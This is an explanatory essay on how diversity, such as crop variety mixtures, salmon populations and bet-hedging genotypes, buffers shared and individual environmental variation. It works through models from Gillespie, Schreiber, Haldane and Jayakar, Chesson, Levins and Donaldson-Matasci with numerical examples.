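Blast is a fungal disease that can destroy much of a rice crop. Farmers in the Chinese province of Yunnan grow a highly valued glutinous rice that is very susceptible to blast, and hybrid rice that resists it better. *Current status and prospects of mixture planting for control of rice blast* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reports that farmers and scientists tested planting the two together in large-scale trials over two consecutive years. Interplanting made blast 94% less severe and raised the yield of the glutinous rice by 89%, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, whose scientists published the result with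 their Chinese partners in *Nature* in 2000.

These percentages describe the susceptible variety, compared with a field of that variety alone. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) later measured both varieties in trials that added a row of glutinous rice after every fourth row of hybrid rice, without removing any hybrid rows. Blast on the glutinous rice fell by more than 90%, and its yield per unit of area rose by 80 to 90%. Blast on the hybrid fell by 30 to 40% and its yield hardly changed, so a grower of hybrid rice would gain some glutinous grain while harvesting about as much hybrid grain as before.

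Much of the protection seems to have come from keeping the glutinous rice drier. It stood 35 to 40 cm taller than the hybrid. At eight in the morning, the air around the glutinous grain heads was saturated on an average of 20 days a season in pure stands, but on only 2.2 days in the mixture. Dew covered 84% of the glutinous rice's leaf area in pure stands and 36% in the mixture. Zhu and colleagues thought that other mechanisms also operated. One is probably the greater distance between glutinous plants, since many spores from an infected plant land on resistant neighbours. Unlike averaging, both mechanisms involve the varieties changing each other's conditions, and both can help in every year that blast occurs.

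### The average variety, the best one and the best guess

The gains are smaller in most crop mixtures. Across 2,539 comparisons from 103 field studies worldwide, mixtures of varieties yielded 3.8% more on average than the same varieties grown separately, with higher yields in 65% of the comparisons. The gain was 16.1% for rice, 8.5% for maize, 4.1% for wheat and 0.9% for barley, and there was none for sorghum. Disease was about 24% lower in the mixtures. The 2018 meta-analysis *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures* selected 32 of 120 publications and found a gain of 3.5% in wheat, rising to 6.2% where disease pressure was high.

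Individual mixtures vary much more than these averages suggest. In the durum wheat trials of *From cultivar mixtures to allelic mixtures*, mixtures yielded 4% more than expected on average, but 43% of them yielded less than expected. At one place in the genome, plots whose two varieties carried different versions of a gene were less productive than plots whose varieties carried the same version. *Mix and manage* reports three years of trials with seven mixtures of wheat varieties exposed to wheat blast. Without fungicide, the effect of mixing ranged from a 27% gain to a 24% loss, with an average gain of 2%.

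All these figures compare a mixture with the average of its component varieties. A farmer who wants the highest yield would prefer to know whether the mixture beats the best variety. But nobody knows at sowing time which variety will turn out best, so in practice the farmer chooses between the mixture and the variety they expect to do best.

Suppose two varieties yield 7 and 6 tonnes per hectare, and which one does better depends on the season. A mixture of the two yields 4% more than their average. Past trials let the farmer pick the better variety three times out of four.

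| What the farmer sows | Expected yield (tonnes per hectare) |
| --- | --- |
| One variety chosen by coin toss | 6.50 |
| The variety that past trials favour | 6.75 |
| The mixture | 6.76 |
| The better variety, known only after the harvest | 7.00 |

The mixture yields clearly more than the average of the two varieties, clearly less than the better one, and about as much as the variety the farmer guesses is better. This result depends on how much the varieties' yields differ. If they yielded 7.5 and 5.5 tonnes, with the same average, a farmer who guessed right more than 63% of the time would do better without the mixture.

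The newest large wheat trial fits this reasoning. In *Wheat variety mixtures enhance yield stability and result in pronounced overyielding*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grew 46 inbred lines, 12 hybrids and 94 mixtures at three sites in Germany over two seasons. Some mixtures yielded more than the better of their components, especially with low inputs. This advantage was smaller when the components' yields differed more.

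Other trials show that beating the best component is harder. In an experiment with 64 mixtures of grasses and other meadow plants, *Resource Availability Alters Biodiversity Effects in Experimental Grass-Forb Mixtures* found that 67% did better than expected from their components, but only 44% did better than their best component. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* reports that two three-variety mixtures yielded about as much as the best single varieties. Their yields were also steadier than those of any variety grown alone, although both mixtures contained one variety with very erratic yields.

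Comparing a mixture with the best variety in the same trial is a harsh test for the mixture. Chance differences between plots partly determine which variety yields most, so that variety's measured yield is probably higher than what it would produce next time. The measured yield of the best of 94 mixtures is probably too high for the same reason.

Evidence on how well people can predict which type will do best comes mainly from salmon. In the mid-twentieth century, the Egegik river system supplied only about 5% of Bristol Bay's catch. It then expanded greatly until the 1990s, when the Nushagak district increased, and in some later years the Nushagak was the most important of all. Lake Iliamna has declined so far that its fish need special protection. According to the researchers, quoted by the University of Washington, managers in the 1950s could have neglected the Egegik and the Nushagak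 with little apparent loss. Webster, Colton and colleagues argue in *Who Should Pick the Winners of Climate Change?* that conserving only the species, genotypes or places that forecasts favour puts at risk the diversity from which the real winners may come.

Steadier yields are another reason for farmers to mix varieties, because a bad year can ruin a farm whose average yield is good. In the 103 field studies, yields varied less from year to year the more varieties a mixture contained, but the number of varieties explained only about 1% of the differences in variability. How the varieties respond to a changing environment matters more. In the maize trials of *Cultivar mixtures increase stability and productivity over time* (2025), yields were steadier where these responses differed more, as the portfolio formula predicts. *Global evidence that plant diversity suppresses pests and promotes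 plant performance* (2026) is newer and more favourable to diversity, but it covers more than mixtures of varieties within one crop.

### Selection inside the mixture

A benefit to the group does not explain why the mixture persists. Suppose a farmer starts with equal amounts of varieties A and B and each year sows seed saved from the last harvest. If mixing reduces disease equally for both varieties, it changes neither one's share of the seed. If A leaves 10% more seed per plant than B each year, it makes up 72% of the field after ten years and 92% after twenty-five.

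The field's yield becomes less steady as its diversity declines. When the shares are unequal, the portfolio formula still holds with the sum of the squared shares in place of 1/n. If the yields of A and B are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the field's yield is 71% of a single variety's at the start, 77% after ten years and 92% after twenty-five.

A crop variety can spread without giving the best harvest. A tall plant that shades its neighbours can leave more seed than they do, even if a field of tall plants would yield less than a field of short ones. Hawks spread among Doves in a similar way while the average payoff falls.

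Changing weather alone does not keep both genotypes in a population. As with the wet and dry specialists, one eventually replaces the other. In the insurance hypothesis, average output rises when the best-suited type takes over, but that takeover can also remove the type the community will need next.

Competition between groups could preserve the mixture only if mixed fields replaced uniform ones faster than selection turns mixed fields into uniform ones, which in the example takes a few decades. Maynard Smith and Price similarly doubted that the good of the species explains limited fighting.

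Movement between places can slow the loss of diversity. In the spatial insurance model that Loreau and two colleagues published in 2003, conditions change at different times in different patches, and species that are losing in one patch can return from another. *Species dispersal and the spatial insurance hypothesis*, a reworking of the model at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, found that diversity falls the longer the simulation runs, while productivity and stability hardly depend on its length. This suggests that productivity and the coexistence of species may be less closely linked than ecologists had believed.

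### What can hold a mixture in place

Farmers can preserve a mixture by choosing its proportions, as they do in Yunnan with rows of glutinous and hybrid rice, so competition in one season's field does not determine what they plant in the next. They keep the glutinous variety because people value its grain, even though it would do badly against blast if grown alone.

Older farming systems can maintain diversity within a single variety. *Extensive immune receptor repertoire diversity in disease-resistant rice landraces* (Gladieux, Fairhead and colleagues, 2024) compared nine landraces, traditional varieties that farmers maintain themselves, with eleven modern varieties. Landraces on Yunnan's Yuanyang terraces rarely suffer severe disease, while commercial inbred lines there are clearly susceptible. The landraces had highly diverse genes for the receptors that recognise pathogens, and some kept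 ancient versions that the modern varieties lack. This is consistent with balancing selection, which keeps several versions of a gene in a population, for instance because parasites evolve to attack the common ones. In that case the mixture persists because rare types do better, and the crop's resilience is a consequence.

Differences between habitats preserve the diversity of the salmon. Each fish returns to spawn where it was born, so it competes mainly with fish from the same place for nest sites and mates. In deep lakes, males grow humped backs that attract females. In shallow streams, a hump would stick out of the water and expose the fish to grizzly bears, and males there are shaped like torpedoes. The humped type can persist in the lakes without doing well in the streams. Selection can favour one type in each place and still leave several hundred different populations in the bay, so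 the salmon fit the view that selection settles on a single type locally. The total catch is stable as a result of this local competition, but selection does not favour any type because it stabilises the catch.

The scale of the group therefore matters. Selection for the best type in each place reduces diversity there but can raise the average across all places. The Ecological Society of America's *Managing ecosystems under climate change using nature's hidden design* (2026) describes portfolio effects at several levels, from habitats and populations to species and the pathways energy takes through an ecosystem.

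People can also weaken these effects without eliminating any population. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) compared sockeye in Bristol Bay, Alaska, with threatened Chinook salmon in the Snake River basin in the north-western United States. Over forty years, more than 90% of the Snake River populations became more synchronised, while the Alaskan sockeye showed no such overall change. Hatchery breeding increased in the Snake River basin over the same period, which fits the concern that hatcheries make populations more alike, although the timing alone does not prove the cause. By the portfolio formula, raising the average correlation among 100 equal populations from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the standard deviation of their total by more than half.

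## Whether everyone meets the same conditions at once

The hedging genotype wins in the rainfall example because every plant meets the same weather (shared variation). If each plant instead had its own even chance of a wet or a dry spot (individual variation), the wet specialist would win, although each plant's odds would be the same.

Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate individual variation with a mother that can lay two eggs in one nest or in two. Each nest floods with probability one half, independently of the others, and a flood kills every egg in it. With either choice, she raises one young on average. If she uses one nest, she raises none or two with equal probability. If she uses two, she raises one young half the time, none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

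In a large population, using two nests instead of one makes almost no difference to the genotype, even though it looks safer. Among thousands of mothers with one nest, close to half lose all their young and close to half raise two, so the genotype averages about one young per mother every year. If using a second nest lowers that average even slightly, the one-nest genotype wins. Explaining a habit as hedging also requires evidence that it lowers the average number of offspring. Starrfelt and Kokko cite a study of frogs in which females that spawned in several nests had more offspring on average, which is enough to explain the habit without hedging.

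If a single flood reached every nest in the valley, the one-nest genotype could disappear in a year. A second nest would help only if it were beyond the flood's reach.

### Gillespie's two results

Gillespie analysed both cases in the 1970s, with offspring numbers scaled so that the average is close to 1. When variation is entirely shared and the population is infinitely large, selection favours the genotype with the higher value of

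μ − τ²/2,

where μ is the genotype's mean number of offspring and τ² is the variance of its average success from one generation to the next. This is the approximation to the geometric mean from the previous discussion of hedging, with μ set to 1 in the denominator. When variation is entirely individual, selection favours the higher value of

μ − σ²/N,

where σ² is the variance in offspring number among individuals of the same generation and N is the size of the population.

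The penalty for individual variation shrinks as the population grows. In the flooding example, σ² is 1 for mothers with one nest and 0.5 for mothers with two. In a population of 100, the second nest is therefore equivalent to an extra 0.5/100, or 0.005, young, and selection favors it only if making it reduces a mother's expected success by less than 0.5%. In a population of 10,000, the reduction must be less than 0.005%.

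Variation in an individual's number of young slightly lowers its average success, because the young compete for a limited number of places and a parent that has many young adds to the crowd they face. Suppose 99 individuals leave 2 young each, and one more leaves 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its share of all the young is 1/199 or 3/201, which averages 0.9975%. An individual that always left 2 would have a share of 1%, so the variation reduces success by about a quarter of one percent. Gillespie's formula gives the same figure, since the variance is 0.25 when the average is scaled to 1, and N is 100.

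### A formula for everything in between

Real conditions are rarely all shared or all individual. A drought may hit most of a valley but miss the plants by the stream. Schreiber derived a single measure of long-term fitness that covers the whole range:

r = μ − ρη²/2 − (1 − ρ)η²/N.

Here μ and η² are the mean and variance of the number of offspring, taken over all individuals of the genotype in all places and years. The correlation ρ measures how alike two randomly chosen individuals of the genotype are in their success within one generation. N is again the population size. A genotype with a higher r than its rival is much more likely to take over from a small share of the population than the rival would be if it started from that share instead.

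The formula splits the variance into a shared part, ρη², and an individual part, (1 − ρ)η². It reduces to Gillespie's result for shared variation when ρ is 1 and to his result for individual variation when ρ is 0. In an infinitely large population, only the shared part matters.

Schreiber applies it to a wet–dry case with slightly different numbers from the rainfall example. His hedging genotype produces 25% dry specialists and 75% wet specialists.

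| Genotype | Dry conditions | Wet conditions | Mean | Variance among individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry specialist | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.051 |
| Wet specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| Hedging genotype | 0.7 | 0.8875 | 0.794 | 0.043 |

If each plant meets wet or dry conditions independently, the wet specialist has the highest mean fitness and the lowest variance, so it wins at any population size. In a large population, its long-term fitness is 0.80, compared with 0.794 for the hedger.

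If all plants meet the same conditions, the wet specialist's full variance reduces its long-term fitness, and r falls to 0.80 − 0.04/2 = 0.78. The hedger's average success is 0.7 in dry years and 0.8875 in wet years, a variance of only 0.009, so its long-term fitness is 0.794 − 0.009/2, or about 0.789. The hedger now does better than the wet specialist, even though its 25% share of dry specialists is below the best share for these numbers, about 36%.

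The table shows r for a population of 500 as the plants' conditions become more alike. A correlation of 0 means that two plants are no more likely than chance to meet the same conditions, and 1 means that all plants always meet the same conditions.

| Correlation in conditions | Wet specialist | Hedging genotype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| 0.2 | 0.796 | 0.793 |
| 0.4 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
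| 0.6 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.789 |

The advantage switches from the wet specialist to the hedger when the correlation in conditions reaches about 0.4. As that correlation rises, the specialist loses fitness faster because its ρ equals the correlation, while the hedger's ρ never rises above 0.205 because it produces both forms.

The hedger needs a higher correlation to win in smaller populations. The wet specialist has a higher mean, which matters equally at every population size, and a lower individual variance, which matters more when N is small. According to the formula, the hedger starts to win at a correlation of about 0.41 with 100 plants, 0.45 with 20 and 0.52 with 10, although the approximation becomes rough in such small populations.

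This is consistent with Gillespie's finding that individual variation is a greater disadvantage in small populations. Although hedging is supposed to reduce variation, only a generalist reduces the variation that each plant faces, so only a generalist gains from small numbers. The gain is slight. Under purely individual variation, a generalist with a fitness of 0.79 in all conditions would beat the wet specialist only in a population of fewer than four.

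Variation in space affects individuals independently only if the young scatter widely. If seeds fall near their parent, relatives meet similar conditions, so their reproductive success is more correlated.

### Few rivals and many attempts

Gillespie's result for individual variation assumes that everyone competes with everyone. Overton and Sharkey (2021) dropped that assumption in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*. In their model, an individual dies at random and only its neighbours compete to replace it, each with a chance proportional to its current fitness.

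Suppose a gap has two neighbours, a hedger whose fitness is always 1 and an ordinary individual whose fitness is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The hedger fills the gap with probability 1/1.5 = 67% when its neighbour's fitness is 0.5 and 1/2.5 = 40% when it is 1.5, an average of 53.3%. The hedger's fitness could fall to 0.866, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 1.5, and it would still fill the gap half the time. With ten of each type around the gap and independent luck for each ordinary individual, hedgers with a fitness of 1 fill it only 50.3% of the time, because their rivals' good and bad luck mostly cancel out. These probabilities do not depend on the size of the whole population. If the ordinary individuals all had good or bad luck together, the figure would be 53.3% for any number of neighbours, as long as the two types were equally common.

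Overton and Sharkey conclude that individual variation can favour hedging in a population of any size if each individual has few competitors. This could help explain hedging-like behaviour in species whose risks seem mostly individual. They mention the sierra dome spider, whose females mate first with the winner of a fight among suitors and then with other males at random, which may protect them when all the fighters are weak. To apply the model to such a species, biologists would have to show that its young compete with few others.

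Averaging can also happen within one lifetime. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within*, simulated asexual populations of up to 5,000 individuals that choose between a safe payoff of 1.8 and a risky one that gives 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, for an average of 2. Individuals make several choices before breeding, and their payoffs add up. The table gives the risky genotype's geometric mean, calculated with their formula, when luck is the same for everyone at each choice but independent from one choice to the next.

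| Choices before breeding | Risky option | Safe option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.80 |

With a single choice, half of all generations are disastrous for the risky genotype. With ten, good luck at one choice usually offsets bad luck at another before it affects breeding. In the simulations, too, risk-taking evolved when individuals made many choices or when their luck was less correlated, while the safe option evolved when they made few choices and their luck was more correlated.

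An animal may decide when to breed only once a year, and the outcome may depend on weather that affects the whole population. It may make hundreds of foraging decisions, with outcomes that differ from one animal to the next. The same species could therefore be cautious about breeding but take risks when foraging.

### Shared shocks in a game

In all these cases a genotype's success depends on conditions, and other genotypes matter only as competitors for places. In a game, payoffs also depend on the opponent's strategy, and a change in conditions can alter the payoffs for all players at once. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) examines how seasonal or random changes in payoffs alter the course of such games.

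Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, add a random shock to the payoff table at each step. If x is the share of cooperators, their equation is

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²].

The strength of selection, s, is how much payoffs affect fitness. π_C and π_D are the average payoffs to cooperators and defectors, as in the ordinary replicator equation. σ_C and σ_D are the sizes of the random swings in those payoffs, multiplied by the square root of s. Even though the swings average zero, the last term helps cooperators when they make up less than half of the population and hurts them when they make up more.

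This happens for the same reason that the dry specialist gains on average when it is rare. Good luck adds more to a small share than bad luck takes away. Suppose a shock either doubles or halves cooperators' fitness relative to defectors, with equal probability. Cooperators that make up 10% of the population then get 11.7% of births on average, and those that make up 90% get 88.3%.

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its opponent a larger benefit, and a defector gives nothing. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating earns c less, so π_C − π_D = −c. Now let all swings be proportional to the average payoffs, with a scale k, so that σ_C − σ_D = −kc. The bracket in the equation becomes

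−c + (½ − x)k²c²,

which is zero when

x = ½ − 1/(k²c).

This share is positive only if k²c is greater than 2. Cooperators then increase when they are below it and decrease when they are above it, so the mixture is stable. With c = 1, cooperators disappear if k is 1, settle at 25% if k is 2, and at 39% if k is 3. They never reach half, however strong the noise. The benefit does not affect their share, but it does affect the population's average payoff. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, the average payoff is 0.5 in a population with 25% cooperators and zero in a population of defectors.

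The shocks have to be very large for this to happen. The condition k²c > 2 means that the variance of the cooperators' relative fitness, measured in logarithms, must exceed twice their average disadvantage. Cooperators with a disadvantage of 1% would need typical swings of at least 14%. If s is 0.1 and c is 1, the cost must have a standard deviation of about 4.5. Cooperating would then give a higher payoff than defecting about 41% of the time, so the players would often not face a social dilemma.

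Noise can also make the outcome depend on the starting point. Wang and colleagues consider a game in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector that meets a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator loses 1. Without noise, defection always wins. With proportional noise, setting the bracket to zero gives three outcomes. Defection still always wins if k is below about 1.22, and cooperators always persist if k is above about 1.41. In between, the result depends on the starting share of cooperators. At k² = 1.75, for example, cooperators disappear if they start below about 4% and otherwise settle at about 29%.

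The equation assumes a well-mixed population so large that chance births and deaths do not matter. It also assumes that selection is weak and that fitness is an exponential function of payoff. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. A single shock affects all players at that step, independently of earlier shocks.

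Wang and colleagues tested some of these assumptions. Noise has the same effect if a random death comes first and the others compete to fill the place, but it has no effect if individuals compare payoffs in pairs and copy the better one with some probability. It also has no effect if all entries in the payoff table fluctuate by the same amount.

The frequency of the shocks matters most for the comparison with hedging. The dry specialist loses to the wet specialist even though it gains on average when rare, whereas cooperators can persist because Wang and colleagues draw a new shock for every birth. Conditions therefore change many times before the population has replaced itself once, so each shock can do little damage and the average change decides the outcome. If the whole population were replaced at once under a single shock, the logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors would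 change each generation by s times the difference in their payoffs. Over many generations the shocks would average out to zero, and defectors would win however strong the noise. Wang and colleagues found much the same results when shocks lasted longer, provided they were still brief compared with the time the population takes to replace itself.

Earlier work on games with random payoffs reaches different conclusions for similar reasons. Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, proved for his version of the model that selection eliminates dominated strategies, which always have lower payoffs than some alternative, even if the shocks never die down. Choudhury and Aydinyan (2023), in *Stochastic replicator dynamics*, study players who imitate others in proportion to payoffs, with separate shocks for each strategy, and find that a dominated strategy can persist if the shocks vary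 enough. Anyone who claims that noise preserves diversity in a game therefore has to specify how the shocks arrive and how strategies spread.

Noise can also steady a population that would otherwise oscillate. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) uses the same equation for a resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. Defectors do better when the resource is plentiful and cooperators when it is scarce, so without noise both the resource and the share of cooperators can cycle indefinitely. Random changes in the resource's availability damp these cycles and lead to a stable mixture in the cases studied. In simulations of 40,000 individuals, the swings shrank as the noise increased.

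### When several genotypes survive shared change

In the classical model of hedging, only one asexual genotype remains when conditions vary in the same way for everyone, but sexual inheritance can change that. In *Polymorphism due to selection of varying direction*, Haldane and Jayakar (1963) considered a gene with two versions, or alleles, one fully dominant over the other, so that only individuals with two copies of the recessive allele show the recessive trait. Let w be the fitness of these individuals relative to everyone else's, which varies from generation to generation. Their condition for both alleles to persist is that the arithmetic mean of w is above 1 and its geometric mean is below 1.

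The arithmetic mean of w determines whether a rare recessive allele spreads, and the geometric mean determines whether a rare dominant allele does. When the recessive allele's share q is small, almost all its copies are in individuals with one copy, whose fitness is unaffected, so its share changes by only about (w − 1)q² per generation. Changes this small add up instead of multiplying, so the allele spreads if the arithmetic mean of w exceeds 1. When the dominant allele is rare, nearly everyone else has the recessive trait, and the dominant allele's share multiplies by about 1/w each generation. It spreads if the product of w over many generations is below 1, which means the geometric mean of w is below 1.

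Suppose the relative fitness w of recessive homozygotes alternates between 2 in wet years and 0.4 in dry ones. Both alleles persist because the arithmetic mean of w, 1.2, is above 1 and the geometric mean, 0.89, is below 1. A rare recessive allele takes about 270 generations to go from 1% to 2%, and its share eventually alternates between about 38% and 46%. An asexual genotype with the same relative fitness would decline by a fifth relative to its rival every two years.

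Cornette (1981) showed in *Deterministic genetic models in varying environments* that Haldane and Jayakar's mathematics did not fully support their conclusions. The general result needs stronger assumptions, and in some cases only a weaker conclusion holds.

Overlapping generations can preserve diversity even without sex. Ecologists call this the storage effect, and it applies to species as well as genotypes. In Chesson's model, described in *The stabilizing effect of a random environment*, the young compete for limited space as if in a lottery. Coexistence requires overlapping generations and birth rates that fluctuate enough for each species to have periods when it increases. Warner and Chesson, in *Coexistence mediated by recruitment fluctuations*, explain that long-lived adults store the gains from good years. Dormant seeds can do the same. The gains matter most to a rare type, which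 can grow very fast in its good years.

In the rainfall example, a rare dry specialist does 1.67 times as well as the wet specialists in a dry year and 0.58 times as well in a wet one. If half the adults survive each year and young replace the rest, the dry specialist's share changes by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.67 = 1.33 in a dry year and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79 in a wet one. The product of these factors is 1.05, so the dry specialist increases. With no surviving adults, the product was 0.967 and it disappeared.

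A rare wet specialist among dry specialists also increases, by 9% over the same two years, so neither can eliminate the other. With these numbers, annual adult survival of about 12% is enough for both to persist. The University of Arizona's page on the storage effect lists this buffering by surviving adults as one of three ingredients. The other two are that the species must respond differently to conditions and that a common species must face more competition in its good years than a rare one does.

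The hedging genotype can still replace both specialists, if it can arise. Its growth factor each year is a weighted average of theirs. If the specialists persist together, the logarithm of each one's growth factor averages zero over time. The logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms whenever the two factors differ, so a rare hedger grows on average and invades. Once it is common, neither specialist can return, although they decline more slowly when generations overlap. Among hedgers that produce 44% dry forms, a dry specialist loses about 8% of its share every two years if no adults survive, about 2% if half survive, and less than 0.1% if nine-tenths do.

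Storage therefore preserves several genotypes permanently only when no single genotype can produce all the forms, or when doing so lowers its fitness too much. Different species easily meet this condition, since an oak cannot produce beech seedlings, but two forms of one species that differ in a single trait meet it less easily. When adults live long, though, the hedger's advantage is so small that chance or a slight loss of fitness could decide the outcome.

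A single genotype can easily vary where it lives. In *Protected Polymorphisms and Evolutionary Stability of Patch-Selection Strategies in Stochastic Environments*, Evans, Hening and Schreiber (2014) modelled genotypes that differ only in how they divide their time among patches of habitat, each with its own crowding and random changes in conditions. Two genotypes persist together if each can increase when rare. This can happen because a genotype that prefers less crowded patches has an advantage.

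They also found conditions for an ESS that uses all the patches. Splitting time equally among n similar patches whose conditions vary independently divides the variance in growth rate by n. If the average growth rate is 0.1 and the variance is 0.4, a population confined to one patch has a long-run growth rate of 0.1 − 0.4/2 = −0.1 and declines, while one spread over four patches has a rate of 0.1 − 0.4/8 = 0.05 and grows. The ESS for random conditions spends less time in the patches that can support the most individuals than the ESS for steady conditions does, and it may use patches that could not sustain a population on their own.

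## Whether a generalist or a sensor can replace diversity

Unpredictable weather that affects the whole population at once does not by itself favor diversity. In the rainfall example, the hedging genotype has a geometric mean fitness of 0.795, so it beats a generalist with a fitness of 0.785 in every year but would lose to one with a fitness of 0.80. It would lose by much more to a genotype that could predict whether a year would be wet or dry and always produce the right specialist, because that genotype would have a fitness of 1 every year.

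### The shape of the trade-off

Levins plotted each form's fitness in wet years against its fitness in dry years to show when a generalist is good enough. He called the points the fitness set. Only its outer edge matters, because a form inside that edge does worse in both kinds of year than some other form or mixture.

If the edge bulges outward, intermediate forms do nearly as well in each condition as the specialists. The line between two forms' points, where their mixtures lie, then runs inside the edge, so some single form does better than the mixture in both kinds of year. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues call this a weak trade-off. Under a strong trade-off, the edge bends inward and the line between two specialists runs outside it, so a mixture can do better than any single form.

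In the rainfall example, the line between the two specialists passes through a fitness of 0.795 in both kinds of year. The generalist, at 0.785, lies just inside it. Raising the generalist's fitness by about 2%, to 0.80, would put it outside the line and change the best strategy from a mixture to the generalist alone.

A strong trade-off favours a mixture only when the whole population shares the same conditions. Levins found the best point on the graph by drawing curves through points with equal growth. If conditions vary between individuals, growth depends on the arithmetic mean of fitness, and the curves are straight lines. The highest line that touches the set always touches at least one single form, so a mixture can at best tie. If conditions are shared, growth depends on the geometric mean and the curves bend. The highest curve can then touch the line between two specialists partway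 along, where a mixture of the two grows fastest.

### Tadpoles in temporary ponds

In the tadpole model of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the trade-off is strong over only part of the range. A tadpole can turn into a frog from 16 days after hatching, and its fitness as a frog rises by one-twelfth for each day it waits after that. If its pond dries up first, it dies. Ponds last 36 days on average in dry years, with a standard deviation of 3 days, and 56 days in wet years, with a standard deviation of 6. A tadpole that changes at x days has an expected fitness of

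f(x) = (x − 16)/12 × the chance that the pond lasts x days.

A tadpole that metamorphoses at 34 days has a fitness of 1.5 if it survives. Its chance of surviving is 75% in a dry year and almost 100% in a wet one, so its expected fitness is 1.12 or 1.50. Waiting until 48 days gives an expected fitness of almost zero in a dry year and 2.42 in a wet one. Metamorphosing at 41 days, halfway between, gives 0.10 in a dry year and 2.07 in a wet one. A genotype that splits its young equally between 34 and 48 days averages 0.56 in dry years and 1.96 in wet ones. Compared with metamorphosing at 41 days, its fitness is more than five times as high in dry years and only 5% lower in wet ones.

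Before 32 days there is no trade-off, because waiting longer raises fitness in both kinds of year. The trade-off is weak from 32 to 34 days and strong from 34 to 48. So if a mixture is best, it consists of some tadpoles that change at 34 days and others that change at 48, with none in between. The table shows how some strategies do if 20% of years are dry.

| Strategy | Dry year | Wet year | Geometric mean |
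| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All change at 48 days | 0.0001 | 2.42 | 0.31 |
| All change at 34 days | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| All change at 36 days (the best single date) | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 52% at 34 days, 48% at 48 days | 0.59 | 1.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 days in dry years, 48 in wet ones | 1.21 | 2.42 | 2.11 |

The 52% follows from the matching rule for reproductive effort. By the method of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, a 34-day tadpole puts 38% of its effort into dry years and a 48-day tadpole puts none. To put 20% of its effort into dry years, a genotype must therefore produce 20/38, or about 52%, of its tadpoles as the 34-day type.

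Hedging is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than 38% of years are dry. At 38%, the best genotype produces only 34-day tadpoles. If dry years are more common, all its tadpoles should have the same date, between 32 and 34 days. Below 38%, each extra percentage point of dry years raises the best share of fast tadpoles by 2.6 points. In a species whose trade-off made hedging worthwhile only between 50% and 52% dry years, one extra point within that range would raise the best share of fast offspring by 50 points.

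Any cost of producing two forms narrows the range of dry-year frequencies over which hedging wins. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues report that a 5% loss of fitness lowers the upper limit from 38% dry years to 25%. But the parameters they list give a limit of about 20%, because hedging beats the best single date by only 5% there.

They also doubled the variation among ponds within each year, to standard deviations of 6 and 12 days. More ponds then dry up early in wet years and late in dry years, so the two kinds of year differ less for a tadpole. The strong trade-off disappears, and a single date does better than a mix of dates however often dry years occur, even though each tadpole faces more uncertainty than before.

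### What a cue is worth

The last row of the tadpole table shows a genotype whose development always matches the kind of year that is coming. Some real tadpoles approximate this by developing faster when the water level in their pond falls. This is an example of phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to take different forms in response to conditions. Its value depends on how reliable the cue is.

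Suppose two conditions are equally likely each year. An individual leaves four offspring if its form matches the condition and none otherwise. Without a cue, the best genotype produces both forms in equal numbers and doubles every year. Suppose instead that everyone receives the same cue, which is right 90% of the time. A genotype that always followed it would die out the first time it was wrong. The best genotype gives 90% of its young the form that suits the predicted condition and 10% the other form. It multiplies by 3.6 when the cue is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong, so its geometric mean growth is 2.89 per year.

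| How often the cue is right | Best yearly growth factor |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (no information) | 2.00 |
| 60% | 2.04 |
| 75% | 2.28 |
| 90% | 2.89 |
| 99% | 3.78 |
| 100% | 4.00 |

A genotype that relies too heavily on the cue grows more slowly. If the cue is right 90% of the time but the genotype gives 99% of its young the form the cue predicts, its growth factor falls to 2.50.

### Why information sets a ceiling

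The general rule uses a measure of uncertainty from information theory called entropy. For conditions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

It is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Suppose each form survives only in its own condition, where it leaves w₁, w₂, … offspring. By the matching rule, the best genotype without a cue then has the long-run rate

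r = p₁ ln(w₁p₁) + p₂ ln(w₂p₂) + … = (p₁ ln w₁ + p₂ ln w₂ + …) − H.

The bracketed term is the growth rate of a genotype that always knows the condition in advance, so not knowing it lowers the rate by the entropy H. A cue changes the probabilities of the conditions, and the best genotype then matches the proportions of its young to the new probabilities. The formula still holds, with H replaced by the average entropy that remains once the cue is known. The cue therefore raises the growth rate by the difference between the two entropies, which is the mutual information between the cue and the condition.

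In the example, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 without a cue. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, it is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325. The difference is 0.368, and e^0.368 = 1.445, the ratio of 2.89 to 2.

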